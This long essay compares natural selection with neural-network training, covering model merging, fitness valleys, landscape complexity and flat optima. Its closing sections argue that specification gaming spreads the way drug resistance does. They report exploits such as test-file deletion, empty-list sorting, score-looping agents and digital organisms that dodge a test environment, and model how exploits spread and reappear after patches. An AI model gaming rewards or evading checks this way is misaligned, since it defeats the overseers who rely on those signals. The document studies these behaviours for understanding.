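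Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes lineages of networks compete. It trains many networks in parallel with different settings, such as learning rates. From time to time, it replaces the parameters and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, then changes the copied settings at random. SGD improves the networks within each lineage, and selection determines which lineages continue. Because copying replaces all of the losing network's parameters, anything useful that only that network had learned is lost, as in clonal interference.

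In reinforcement learning, a single set of parameters can also produce a varied population of behaviours. The answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt compete, but they share the same parameters, so they cannot evolve separately.

### Why crossing two networks usually fails

Taking half the parameters from one trained network and half from another, or averaging the two networks' parameters, usually gives a network that performs badly. One reason is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements. Two training runs that start from different random parameters are unlikely to arrive at the same one.

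A network with two hidden units shows the problem. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The network computes the absolute value of *x* with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1. Averaging these two networks gives weights 0 and 0, so the result always outputs zero. Crossing them by taking the first unit of one and the second unit of the other gives weights 1 and 1, or −1 and −1, and the child is wrong for every input except zero. If we first swap the units of the second network, the parents are identical, and averaging or crossing them gives a network that still computes the absolute value.

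Sexual reproduction largely avoids this problem because the parents inherited their genes from common ancestors, in nearly the same order. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen imitated this in NEAT, a 2002 method for evolving networks. It gives every new connection a historical number, which offspring inherit, and crosses two networks by lining up connections with the same number.

Recombination can fail between populations that share an ancestor but have since separated. Suppose one population acquires mutation A and another acquires mutation B, each harmless where it arose. Selection has never acted on A and B together, so hybrids that inherit both may die or be sterile. Such incompatibilities are one way a species splits into two. Critics of the correspondence between evolution and SGD expect a population spread over a network's loss landscape to split quickly into many separate lineages.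 The population would then resemble a set of independent training runs, and recombination between lineages would usually fail.

### When merging works

Merging is most reliable when the networks share part of their training. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained a network, made two copies and trained the copies on different random batches. When they made the copies early, the average of the two final networks did badly, but when they made them after a modest amount of shared training, the loss stayed low all along the straight line between the two. Hoy and colleagues' ES and GRPO models, which both started from the same language model, also had no barrier between them.

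In "Model soups" (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained image model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting parameters, including a model only if it improved the average's accuracy on held-out images. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single model and took no more compute to run. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) combined skills by fine-tuning copies of a model on separate tasks and adding the sum of their parameter changes to the original model. This works less well when two tasks need opposite changes to the same parameters.

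Independently trained networks need their units matched before they are averaged. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa reordered the units of one network to resemble those of the other as closely as possible. This removed the loss barrier between sufficiently wide image-recognition networks, but not between narrower ones. They also matched and averaged two networks trained on different parts of a data set. The averaged network had a lower loss on new images than either parent, but a higher loss than a network trained on all the data.

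## What a local search cannot reach

Recombination and merging can only combine improvements that a lineage or a network already has. Those improvements come from local search, which evaluates each move by its immediate effect on the score. Natural selection and SGD never move to a worse design because it will lead to a better one, the way a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later. They sometimes move to a worse design by accident, through drift or batch noise, and several ways of crossing a valley depend on such accidents.

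### Five mutations in a resistance enzyme

How much this restricts evolution depends on the landscape, and biologists have measured a small one in detail. Many bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics with an enzyme called beta-lactamase, which breaks the drugs down. It takes 0.088 micrograms per millilitre of the antibiotic cefotaxime to stop the bacteria from growing, but five particular mutations in the enzyme's gene together raise that to 4,100.

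The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance each gave *E. coli*. They assumed that each mutation spreads through the population before the next appears, and that only mutations that raise resistance spread. Under these assumptions, selection can follow an order if every step raises resistance, which was true of only 18 of the 120.

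Two of the mutations show why order matters. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but less stable, and on its own it raises resistance from 0.088 to 1.4. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, which has no measurable benefit in the original enzyme but raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 after G238S. Selection can therefore favour M182T as the second mutation but not as the first. According to *Dynamic signature of activity-stability tradeoff in lactamase evolution*, this trade-off between activity and stability is common in protein evolution.

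Even the 18 open orders are not equally likely. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two of those orders together should occur about half the time. Local search limited the order in which mutations could accumulate on this landscape, but no population would get stuck before reaching the best combination, because every other combination had at least one mutation that improved it.

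The figure of 18 also depends on strict assumptions. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the data with other kinds of change allowed:

| Changes allowed | Possible paths | Paths open to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single beneficial mutations | 120 | 18 |
| The same, plus mutations with no measurable effect | 120 | 78 |
| Single or double beneficial mutations | 450 | 147 |
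| Single beneficial mutations and their reversals | over 18 billion | 27 |

Double mutations open extra paths, but many of these would rarely occur. If only single beneficial mutations are possible and each is equally likely to spread, two populations have a 7.8% chance of following exactly the same path. If double mutations are also possible but only 1% as likely as single ones, the chance is still 6.6%.

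### How populations cross valleys

A population can cross a fitness valley if a harmful mutation spreads by drift. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses a standard formula for the probability of this. Under this formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has about a 1 in 316 chance of taking over a population of 100, and about a 1 in 24 billion chance in a population of 1,000.

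Large populations have another way across. A few individuals carry the harmful mutation at any time, and one of their descendants may acquire a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial. The double mutant can then spread although the first mutation never became common. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. If the first mutation lowers fitness by δ and the pair raises it by *s*, successful double mutants arise at a rate of about

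*N*μ₁ × (1/δ) × μ₂ × 2*s*

per generation, where *N* is the population size and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two mutation rates. Each new harmful mutation leaves about 1/δ carriers in total before it disappears. Each carrier has a chance μ₂ of producing a double mutant, which survives drift with a probability of about 2*s*. For a population of one million, with both mutation rates at one in a million, δ at 1% and *s* at 10%, a crossing starts about once in 50,000 generations.

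Ochs and Desai asked how often a population crosses a fitness valley, by acquiring a harmful mutation and then a second that makes the pair beneficial, when it could instead acquire a mutation that helps immediately but leads to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the dead end. In these populations, drift is too weak to spread the harmful mutation, and double mutants are too rare to appear before the immediately helpful mutation has taken over. Crossing depends on chance and population size, and nothing in the population predicts the benefit, although Ochs and Desai call the populations that cross "farsighted".

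Valley crossing may be fairly common in real genes. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated very small proteins under conditions like those in human mitochondria. After the equivalent of six million years, about 3% of gene copies had crossed a valley in which fitness fell by at least 0.6%. They estimate that about 10% would do so if the genes were twice as long. In the deepest crossings, though, the second mutation mostly restored a similar amino acid at the same site, so those genes ended up close to where they started.

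### How populations avoid valleys

A population may also be able to go around a valley. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives an example with three genes. Changing the first two genes one at a time lowers fitness, but both changes are beneficial once the third gene has mutated. The third gene can then change back. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that such detours help adaptation on a measured protein landscape.

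Gene duplication removes some fitness valleys. Copying errors sometimes leave an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep performing the original function while the other accumulates mutations that would be harmful if it were the only copy. Most duplicates lose their function, but a few acquire a new one.

In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium receives a working gene from another organism and skips the intermediate steps. *E. coli* can become resistant to cefotaxime this way, as well as through the five mutations. The genes for CTX-M enzymes, which break down cefotaxime, came from the chromosomes of *Kluyvera*, another group of bacteria, and spread to *E. coli* on transferable pieces of DNA. These genes still evolved by local search, but in other species and under different selection.

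A valley can also disappear for a while when conditions change. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* measured combinations of beta-lactamase mutations against 15 antibiotics and found that a mutation's benefit depends on both the drug and the other mutations. A mutation harmful under one drug may therefore spread under another. Roy adds that mutations that reduce resistance can accumulate while no drug is present.

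### Steps, noise and saddles in training

Ordinary SGD has only one set of parameters, so it has no counterpart to stochastic tunnelling, in which a few individuals enter a fitness valley while the rest of the population stays on the peak. SGD can leave a valley in the loss if its steps are too large for it to settle there. As with the duplicated modules, each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. A learning rate η of 0.05 is too large for a valley with a curvature of 100, but not for one with a curvature of 1. Large steps can therefore carry SGD out of a narrow valley, but where it lands is a matter of chance, because the slope at the starting point gives no information about the far side.

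Batch noise can have a similar effect. At the bottom of a valley the average slope is zero, but individual batches still have slopes. Several batches in a row that push the parameters the same way may carry them over a low barrier. Larger batches average out more of the noise, just as larger populations weaken drift. Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that batch noise and large learning rates help networks perform well on new data, and that engineers who use very large batches can recover some of the benefit by adding noise.

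The number of parameters may matter even more. A point where all the slopes are zero is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction from it. If the loss falls in at least one direction and rises in others, the point is a saddle. The earlier loss of 4 − *ab* has a saddle at *a* = *b* = 0. A search that could move only along the line *b* = −*a* would find a minimum there, because the loss along that line is 4 + *a*². A search that can move both parameters freely also has the direction *b* = *a* available, along which the loss falls as 4 − *a*².

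A point with zero slope is a minimum if the loss curves upward in every direction. If each direction were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of this in 100 dimensions would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Real curvatures are not independent, and at low losses most directions curve upward. Yann Dauphin and colleagues (2014) found in small networks that zero-slope points with higher losses had a larger share of directions that curved downward. This suggests that a large network is unlikely to get trapped while its loss is still high, although a saddle can slow it down. Genomes also have many dimensions, which is why a third gene can provide a detour.

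### Paths between trained networks

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but that doesn't mean that they lie in separate valleys. Take the loss

(*x*² + *y*² − 1)²

which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both perfect solutions. The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, but a search can go from one to the other along the circle without any increase. If *y* were stuck at zero, the two solutions would be separate minima with a barrier between them.

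In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks from different random starting points, kept both fixed and joined them by a curve with a single adjustable bend. They then adjusted the position of the bend to lower the average loss at random points along the curve. Both the loss and the accuracy on new images stayed nearly constant from one end to the other, which researchers call mode connectivity. Felix Draxler and colleagues independently found similar curved paths the same year.

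These experiments are good evidence against the idea that the loss landscape is many isolated pits, at least for the solutions that SGD normally finds, but they are weaker evidence about where SGD can go. Garipov and colleagues knew both ends of the path before they looked for it, whereas a training run has no information about a second solution, and a level path has no slope to follow. The two ends also had similar losses, so the result doesn't show whether a path leads to some much better solution that no training run has found.

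The networks along a low-loss path also do not all work in the same way. Garipov and colleagues improved accuracy by combining the predictions of several networks from the same curve, which would not help if all of them made the same mistakes. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2023) found low-loss curves even between networks that relied on different features of an image, although the straight line between such networks had a barrier. The lack of a barrier on the straight line between the ES and GRPO models is therefore a stronger sign of similarity than a low-loss curve would be.

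### Peaks that are too far away

A local search can also fail by taking too long, even where nothing blocks its way. Kaznatcheev studied this in the NK model, in which the fitness contribution of each of *n* genes depends on *K* other genes. If *K* is zero, any uphill path reaches the peak in at most *n* steps. He proved that if *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting genotypes from which every uphill path takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some positive constant *c*.

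A path can be this long because a few extra genes can double its length. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes a landscape of two-valued variables, with one on its own and the rest in *n* blocks of four. On one uphill path, each block adds nine steps and causes the full climb through the smaller landscape below it to happen twice. The path has 10 × 2ⁿ − 9 steps, so with 30 blocks, or 121 variables, it has about 10.7 billion.

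Other uphill paths on that landscape may be much shorter. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed landscapes on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. Relatively few of the variables interact. Algorithms that are not limited to local moves can efficiently find the best point on landscapes with such sparse interactions, so the difficulty comes from the local search and not from the problem itself.

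Even a single peak with a short path to it can be hard to find. Kaznatcheev adapted a result from linear programming to show this for some single-peaked landscapes. On these landscapes, a path of at most *n* steps to the peak always exists, but a population that takes random beneficial mutations almost always follows one whose length grows exponentially with the cube root of *n*.

Kaznatcheev extended this work in a 2019 paper in *Genetics*, which argues that computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution. On hard landscapes, a population cannot reach a peak in any realistic time, so it can keep improving without limit. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes this as consistent with long-term evolution experiments, in which selection weakens slowly. In one of them, *E. coli* were still gaining fitness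 after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This does not prove that the landscape is hard because, as Kaznatcheev noted in 2013, the bacteria may have crossed small valleys from one easily reached peak to another.

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding even one point where gradient descent stops is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. This holds even if the search has only two parameters and stays inside a square. The stopping point need not be a good solution, or even a minimum.

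The proof applies only when the required precision is exponentially fine. Otherwise gradient descent solves the problem in reasonable time with any number of parameters, as the earlier bound on progress per step shows. If the largest curvature is *L* and the learning rate is 1/*L*, each step lowers the loss by at least |*g*|²/(2*L*), where |*g*| is the length of the gradient. The search can therefore take at most

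2*L* × (starting loss − lowest loss) / ε²

steps before the gradient's length falls below ε. With *L* = 100, a starting loss 10 above the lowest and ε = 0.01, that is 20 million steps. Each extra decimal digit of precision multiplies the limit by 100, so the number of steps is exponential only in the number of digits.

A small gradient may just mean that the search is near a saddle. Simon Du and colleagues (2017) built landscapes on which gradient descent takes exponentially long to get past a series of saddles, while a version with a little added noise takes only polynomial time.

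Precision limits the biological result in a similar way. An exponentially long climb needs either an enormous total gain in fitness or steps with tiny benefits. In a population of one million, drift largely determines what happens to mutations with a benefit below about one part in a million. If every step must raise fitness by at least that much, a thousandfold increase can take at most about 7 million steps. A population on a hard landscape might never reach the exact peak but still get to a point where selection has little effect.

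These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist, but not that natural selection or neural-network training often encounters them. By 2013, the largest complete landscape that biologists had measured covered six genetic sites, far too few to tell how common hard landscapes are. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues argue that exponential times are common, and find them on many landscapes even where selection gives broad guidance toward the target. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez identified a class of single-peaked landscapes on which random uphill steps reach the peak quickly but always taking the steepest step can take exponentially long. A result about one kind of local search may therefore not hold for another.

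### Why both searches favour broad optima

Where a search can reach several optima, it tends to end up on a broad one. In evolution this follows from mutation. Suppose one genotype leaves 3 offspring and sits on a narrow peak, where 80% of mutations are fatal. Another leaves 2.4 offspring on a broad peak, where only 20% are. If each offspring has *U* new mutations on average, the expected numbers of surviving offspring are 3e^(−0.8*U*) and 2.4e^(−0.2*U*):

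| Mutations per offspring | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.77 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.96 |

The broad peak wins once *U* exceeds about 0.37. Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001) observed this effect, which they called "survival of the flattest", in digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors. At high mutation rates, slower-copying programs displaced faster ones because they tolerated mutations better.

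In training, the step size η has a similar effect, since gradient descent cannot settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when networks train on the full data set, the largest curvature often rises to about this limit and stays near it while the loss continues to fall. Batch noise also pushes training toward wider valleys, because the same displacement raises the loss more in a narrow one.

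Evolution strategies (ES) favour broad optima directly, because they improve the average score of many noisy copies. Noise of standard deviation σ raises the average loss near a minimum by about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures. With σ = 0.1, a narrow minimum with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100 has an average loss of 0.5, while a broad one with a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 has an average loss of 0.105. ES therefore favour the broad minimum, even though its lowest point is higher. With σ = 0.01, they favour the narrow one. Joel Lehman and colleagues (2018) tested this on a simulated walking robot. Networks trained by ES kept more of their performance under random changes to their parameters than networks trained by a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method.

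Many researchers think that flat minima also help a network perform well on new data, but the evidence is mixed. One problem is that flatness depends on how we write the network down. The two-parameter network from the first section multiplies its input by 3 and then by 0.5. Using 30 and 0.05 instead gives the same output for every input, but the curvature with respect to the second parameter rises from 36 to 3,600. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness has more to do with how many redundant ways a network has to recognise the same feature. Redundancy would protect a network against changes to its parameters without necessarily helping it with unfamiliar data.

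### A search and what it produces

A search without foresight can produce a system that has foresight. Natural selection never favors a harmful change because of a later gain, but it produced brains that can plan a queen sacrifice in chess. This could happen if the early stages of foresight were already useful. An animal that predicts where its prey will be in half a second catches more than one that reacts only to where the prey is now, and predicting a full second ahead may be better still.

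Several theories of how people cope with hard choices assume that evolution has equipped them with suitable shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that finding the right shortcuts would itself be an intractable problem for evolution. If people do the hard work themselves, evolution only has to "select general-purpose problem-solving abilities".

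Gradient descent could build a planner in the same way, if each small improvement in predicting the effects of actions lowers the loss. The limits of local search would still apply to changes in the network's parameters, but not to the actions the network chooses. By predicting the effects of its actions, the network could flip the robot arm's block on the first attempt, even if it had never been rewarded for anything similar.

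## The case that specification gaming is selected like drug resistance

The robot arm could also have learned to flip the block without predicting anything, if it first flipped it by accident and training then rewarded the movement. Bacteria become resistant to drugs in much the same way, without planning.

### Variants that exist before the attack

When a virus attacks a flask of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. Hours or days later, it often turns cloudy again with resistant bacteria. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) set out to learn where these came from. Contact with the virus might have made a few cells resistant, or a few cells might already have been resistant through mutation and survived when the virus killed all the others.

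Both hypotheses allow the same average number of resistant cells, but they predict different amounts of variation between cultures. Suppose many small cultures grow through ten doublings before the virus arrives, and then average 10 resistant cells each. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average, so the variance is 10 and nearly all cultures have between 4 and 16 resistant cells.

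If mutation causes resistance, earlier mutations leave more resistant cells, because a mutant's descendants are resistant too. Suppose the last of ten doublings produces an average of one new mutant per culture. The doubling before it involves half as many cells, so it averages one mutant for every two cultures, but each of those mutants has become two cells by the end. The first doubling produces a mutant in one culture out of 512, and that mutant leaves 512 resistant cells. Each doubling therefore adds 1 to the average number of resistant cells per culture, so the average is again 10. Each doubling also adds to the variance its average number of new mutants times the square of the family size, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A few cultures hit a "jackpot" of several hundred resistant cells, while many have hardly any.

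Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, report that the variance between small separate cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. As a control, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single large culture in each of three experiments, and the variances were only 15, 27 and 3.8. The large differences between separate cultures showed that the mutations had occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. Biologists call this experiment the fluctuation test.

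Luria and Delbrück claimed this only for the one strain and virus they had tested. By one estimate, about half of bacteria have a CRISPR-Cas system, which can store a piece of viral DNA after an attack and so make the cell's descendants immune. The strain they tested happened to lack a working one. Joshua and Esther Lederberg confirmed the mutation hypothesis for drugs in 1952 by breeding streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* from cells that had never been exposed to streptomycin.

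### How resistance spreads and escalates

A drug makes resistance common by killing the bacteria that compete with resistant ones. If ten bacteria in a billion are resistant, a dose that kills the rest leaves those ten with all the food and space, and after about 27 doublings their descendants number about a billion.

Resistance often harms bacteria, for example by slowing their growth, and later mutations can reduce the harm. Stephanie Schrag and Véronique Perrot reported in 1996 that streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* made proteins more slowly than normal, and that further mutations restored much of the speed without removing the resistance. Similarly, in the beta-lactamase enzyme, the mutation M182T makes up for the stability lost through G238S.

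High resistance usually develops in steps. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) made these steps visible on a 120 by 60 centimetre plate. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes the plate as having bands of increasing antibiotic dose under a layer of soft agar through which bacteria can swim. The bacteria start in a drug-free band. Once they have used up the food there, only mutants that tolerate the next dose can spread into the next band.

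Within 11 days, *E. coli* was growing at 1,000 times the antibiotic dose that would have killed the starting strain. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar experiment in which bacteria reached the highest of five increasing ampicillin doses within nine days.

The intermediate doses matter because several mutations rarely arise together. If high resistance takes three mutations, each with a chance of one in 100 million per cell division, all three occur together in about one in 10²⁴ divisions. If each mutation helps the bacteria survive the next dose, a few hundred million divisions per step are enough. The most resistant bacteria do not always lead the advance, since reaching the food first can matter more than resistance. Baym and colleagues found less resistant mutants at the front and more resistant ones behind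 them.

### The same stages in training

In reinforcement learning, the variants are the different outputs that a policy samples for the same task. They may include an exploit before training has ever rewarded it. The update then raises the probability of outputs that earned more than average, and other outputs become less common because probabilities add up to one. If the exploit first appears with useless actions that lower the reward, versions without those actions earn more and can replace it over later updates.

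Exploits can also develop in steps. Suppose an exploit requires three unusual actions, each with a probability of 0.1%. The policy takes all three once in a billion attempts. But if the first action earns extra reward by itself, training can make it routine, then do the same for the second and the third. Partial credit in the reward can therefore have the same effect as the intermediate doses on the plate.

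### Why training reinforces only what it samples

The policy-gradient formula from the first section explains why an exploit has to occur before training can reinforce it. In the same notation, the expected reward is

*J* = sum of π(*a*)*R*(*a*) over all outputs

Changing the network's parameters changes the probabilities, but the reward for a given output stays the same. The slope of *J* with respect to the parameters is therefore

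∇*J* = sum of *R*(*a*)∇π(*a*)

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(*a*) = π(*a*)∇ log π(*a*). Substituting this gives

∇*J* = sum of π(*a*) × *R*(*a*)∇ log π(*a*)

A sum weighted by probabilities is an average, so this is the earlier formula. The formula does not include the slope of the reward, so an exploit with a very high reward may be one word away from a sampled output and still not affect the update.

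If an exploit's probability is one in a million, the chance of missing it in 100,000 independent samples is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. It takes about 3 million samples to reduce that chance to 5%. The probability in the starting model therefore matters a great deal. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of shortcuts and cheating, so some exploits are probably much more common from the start than they would be in a random search.

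### The replicator equation

The simplest policy has a separate adjustable number for each output, called a logit, and makes the output's probability proportional to e raised to that number. Differentiating *J* for this policy gives

slope for the logit of *a* = π(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*)

where *R̄* is the average reward. Evolutionary game theory has an almost identical formula, the replicator equation, for how a type spreads through a population:

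rate of change of π(*a*) = π(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*)

Here π(*a*) is the type's share of the population and *R*(*a*) is its fitness. A gradient step changes the type's logit by π(*a*)(*R*(*a*) − *R̄*), whereas selection changes the share itself by that amount. Each logit would have to rise at the rate *R*(*a*) − *R̄*, without the factor π(*a*), to produce the replicator equation.

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues point out that the extra factor makes rare outputs slow to spread. A resistant bacterium divides just as fast whether it is one of ten or one of a billion, but a policy rarely samples a rare output, so training rarely reinforces it. Hennes and colleagues remove the factor by skipping the part of the gradient that passes through the conversion from logits to probabilities.

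Other methods are closer to selection even without this change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural gradient, which preconditions the gradient based on how the logits affect the probabilities, follows the replicator equation exactly. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the same form for an idealised PPO with infinitely small steps.

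### How quickly an exploit takes over

Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 0.1% and earns 0.8 more reward than the intended behaviour, which is the only alternative. Under the replicator equation with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^0.08, or about 1.083. Under the plain policy gradient, the exploit's probability *p* rises by about 0.16*p*²(1 − *p*)² per step. The table shows how many steps each method takes, assuming enough samples to measure the averages accurately.

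| Probability of the exploit | Steps, replicator equation | Steps, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 5,650 |
| 10% | 59 | 6,250 |
| 50% | 86 | 6,330 |
| 90% | 114 | 6,410 |
| 99% | 144 | 7,010 |

The exploit comes to dominate under both methods, but with the plain policy gradient it takes most of the run to reach 1% and then only about 760 steps to go from 1% to 90%. An exploit that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been spreading slowly for a long time, so the apparent jump is not evidence of insight by the network.

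Lowering the starting frequency from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the time to reach 50% to about 173 steps under the replicator equation, but increases it to more than 6 million steps under the plain policy gradient.

Commonly used methods differ from both columns. GRPO, for example, divides each answer's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with a single exploit, this raises the exploit's advantage from 0.7 to about 2.6. The step counts are also calculated as if every output had its own logit, which is not true of any large network.

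When several exploits earn the same reward, the replicator equation keeps the ratios between them constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the plain gradient instead increases the lead of whichever exploit was initially most common. Which exploit comes to dominate may then depend on small differences in the starting model.

### Selection between two built-in behaviours

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a language model already has. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "A" correctly and refused questions labelled "B". Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels.

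They then trained the model with GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The same collapse occurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The reward did not cover B questions, but refusing them became universal because the character that answered A questions correctly also refused B ones. Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral or harmful mutation spreads because it lies close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome.

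In another version of the experiment, the characters had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Only the Chinese-reasoning character answered B questions correctly, and rewarding those answers increased Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can act almost purely by selection. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the two behaviours into the model, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary models contain such separate alternatives. The model also earned its reward by answering correctly rather than by gaming it.

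### Gaming without a planner

If selection alone can produce specification gaming, systems too simple to plan should also game their objectives. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples of this from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. The creatures had small neural networks to move their joints, but they did not need to predict the score to fall over. Any mutation that made a creature taller made it fall faster and therefore have more offspring.

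GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutation and selection, produced exploits that look even more like deliberate cheating. Researchers tested one sorting program by checking whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and because of a flaw in the test, every program then received a perfect score. A random change was enough to produce this exploit, and selection could not have favoured the variant for deleting the files, since its rivals gained as much as it did.

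Game-playing networks provide examples closer to modern AI. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a network on the Atari game Q\*bert. The network learned to complete the first level in a sequence that triggered a bug, after which the platforms blinked and the points kept accumulating. This raised the best reported score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of one version of the game had not known about the bug.

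In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a reinforcement learning agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

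These two cases are weaker evidence than the falling towers. The networks chose actions from the screen without a built-in planner, but Lehman and colleagues do not report examining what the Q\*bert network computed. Still, neither exploit required foresight to get started. A boat that sometimes wanders into the lagoon earns points there, and training can reinforce the movements that keep it there.

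Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test failed to reveal some mutants' ability to copy themselves faster.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Selection produced this behavior, which we would call deception in a person, because mutants that happened to stop under those inputs survived the test and then copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

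Lehman and colleagues chose their examples from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that selection can produce such behaviour but not how often it does. One example also suggests why an unintended solution often comes first. Robots that evolved to move toward a light usually spun their way there instead of steering smoothly, because spinning worked for a very large share of the possible control settings, whereas smooth steering needed a delicate balance. Spinning was not an exploit, but a search with no foresight should likewise tend to find exploits first when they work across many settings.

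### What happens after a patch

When designers remove the reward for one exploit, the selection account predicts that the next behaviour to take over will be one the policy already produces occasionally. It need not be the intended one. Consider three behaviours, with training that follows the replicator equation at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Behaviour | Reward | Probability at the start | Probability after 200 steps |
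|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.2 | 99.89% | 0.01% |
| Exploit 1 | 1.0 | 0.10% | 99.81% |
| Exploit 2 | 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.18% |

Exploit 2 is still rare after 200 steps, but it has gone from about 10,000 times less common than the intended behaviour to 16 times more common. It earned more reward than the intended behaviour throughout, although Exploit 1 spread faster than both. If the designers now cut the reward for Exploit 1 to zero and continue training, the intended behaviour does not return, and Exploit 2 reaches 50% after about 79 more steps.

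The designers could instead fix the reward and restart from the original model. Exploit 2 would then have to grow from 0.01%, which takes about 154 steps. With too few samples, it might not appear at all. If this account is right, the checkpoint from which training resumes after a patch should affect how soon the next exploit spreads.

The plain policy gradient reacts to a patch more slowly, because every alternative to Exploit 1 has become rare. Hennes and colleagues tested it in a coin-matching game where the opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. When they added a third action that always lost, the plain policy gradient fell behind the best fixed choice, and the gap grew in proportion to the length of the game. A method equivalent to replicator dynamics kept the gap constant. A patched model might therefore keep repeating an exploit that no longer earns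 reward.

Digital evolution has often replaced one exploit with another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

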